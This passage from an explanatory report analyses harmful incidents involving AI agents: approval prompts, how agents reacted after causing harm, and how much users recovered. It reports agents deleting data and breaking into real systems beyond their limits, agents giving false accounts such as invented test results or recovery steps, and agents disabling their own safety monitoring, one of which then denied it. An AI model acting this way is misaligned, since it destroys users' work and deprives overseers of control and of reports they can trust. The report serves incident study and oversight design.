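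User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval screen didn't show what would happen. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup file may look routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The user sees the exact command but doesn't know which files it will change, so reading the screen more carefully would help little.

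The 80 reports make up about 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started with approval requests switched off, so they don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. The comparison is also too rough to show that automatic approval is safe, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and include weaknesses that never harmed anyone. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many actions of similar difficulty agents took with and without approval.

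Zhong and colleagues also looked at what agents did after causing harm or taking part in a demonstrated attack. In 68% of the cases where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or invented steps for recovering the data. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but public reports can rarely show whether an agent intended to deceive.

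Most users noticed the damage immediately in reports that made this clear, but 10% found out only later and 8% remained unaware. These figures probably understate hidden damage, since people don't report a loss they haven't discovered, and a password an agent has sent to a stranger is harder to notice than a missing folder.

Of the cases with a known recovery outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss. In the other 60%, users could restore the files, though about half of these cases took considerable effort. The agent can hinder recovery by inventing steps that waste time or make the damage worse, or by falsely reporting that all is well, which can delay a search for backups.

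### Explanations after harm

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's data and then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. If the customer had believed this, they might have given up on data they could still recover. Trying the restore function was a better test than asking the agent again, because a second answer could have come from the same mistaken assumption.

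Sometimes an agent's actions are clear but its motive isn't. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions had described the situation as a simulation. Anthropic judged the models' motives from their reasoning and concluded that they had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

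A model that misunderstands its surroundings may need clearer information, while one that ignores good evidence needs different training or stricter limits. However, tests of faithfulness have shown that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its action. So although a written plan to hide a break-in would be strong evidence of concealment, the lack of one is weaker evidence that the model had nothing to hide.

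In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Logs can disprove such a denial only if the agent cannot alter or switch off the system that keeps them.

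The Replit case shows that an agent doesn't always know whether the damage it caused is reversible. As a single case, it can't show how often agents make this mistake, or whether a better explanation would have prevented the loss. Dramatic cases also get more attention than the many in which an agent correctly reports a small error and the user fixes it.

We could learn more from incidents if companies published the agent's account, an independent log and the user's decisions in order. Investigators could then see whether the user had doubted the agent, whether the screen showed the information needed to stop it, and how much damage was still avoidable. They should record near misses in the same way. When an approval request leads a traveller to notice a wrong date, no incident occurs, but such cases are the best for learning which explanations help.
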